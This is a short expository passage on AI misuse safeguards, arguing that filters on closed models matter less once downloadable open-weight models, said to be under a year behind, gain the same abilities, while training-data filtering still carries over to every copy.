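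Attackers also have little reason to work at getting past a model's filters if they can get the same ability more easily elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Filters on a closed model can therefore keep a dangerous ability hard to obtain only until a downloadable model has it too. At that point graded access and account bans no longer help, because people can run the downloaded model without an account. Filtering the training data can still help, because the gaps it leaves in a model's knowledge remain in every downloaded copy.
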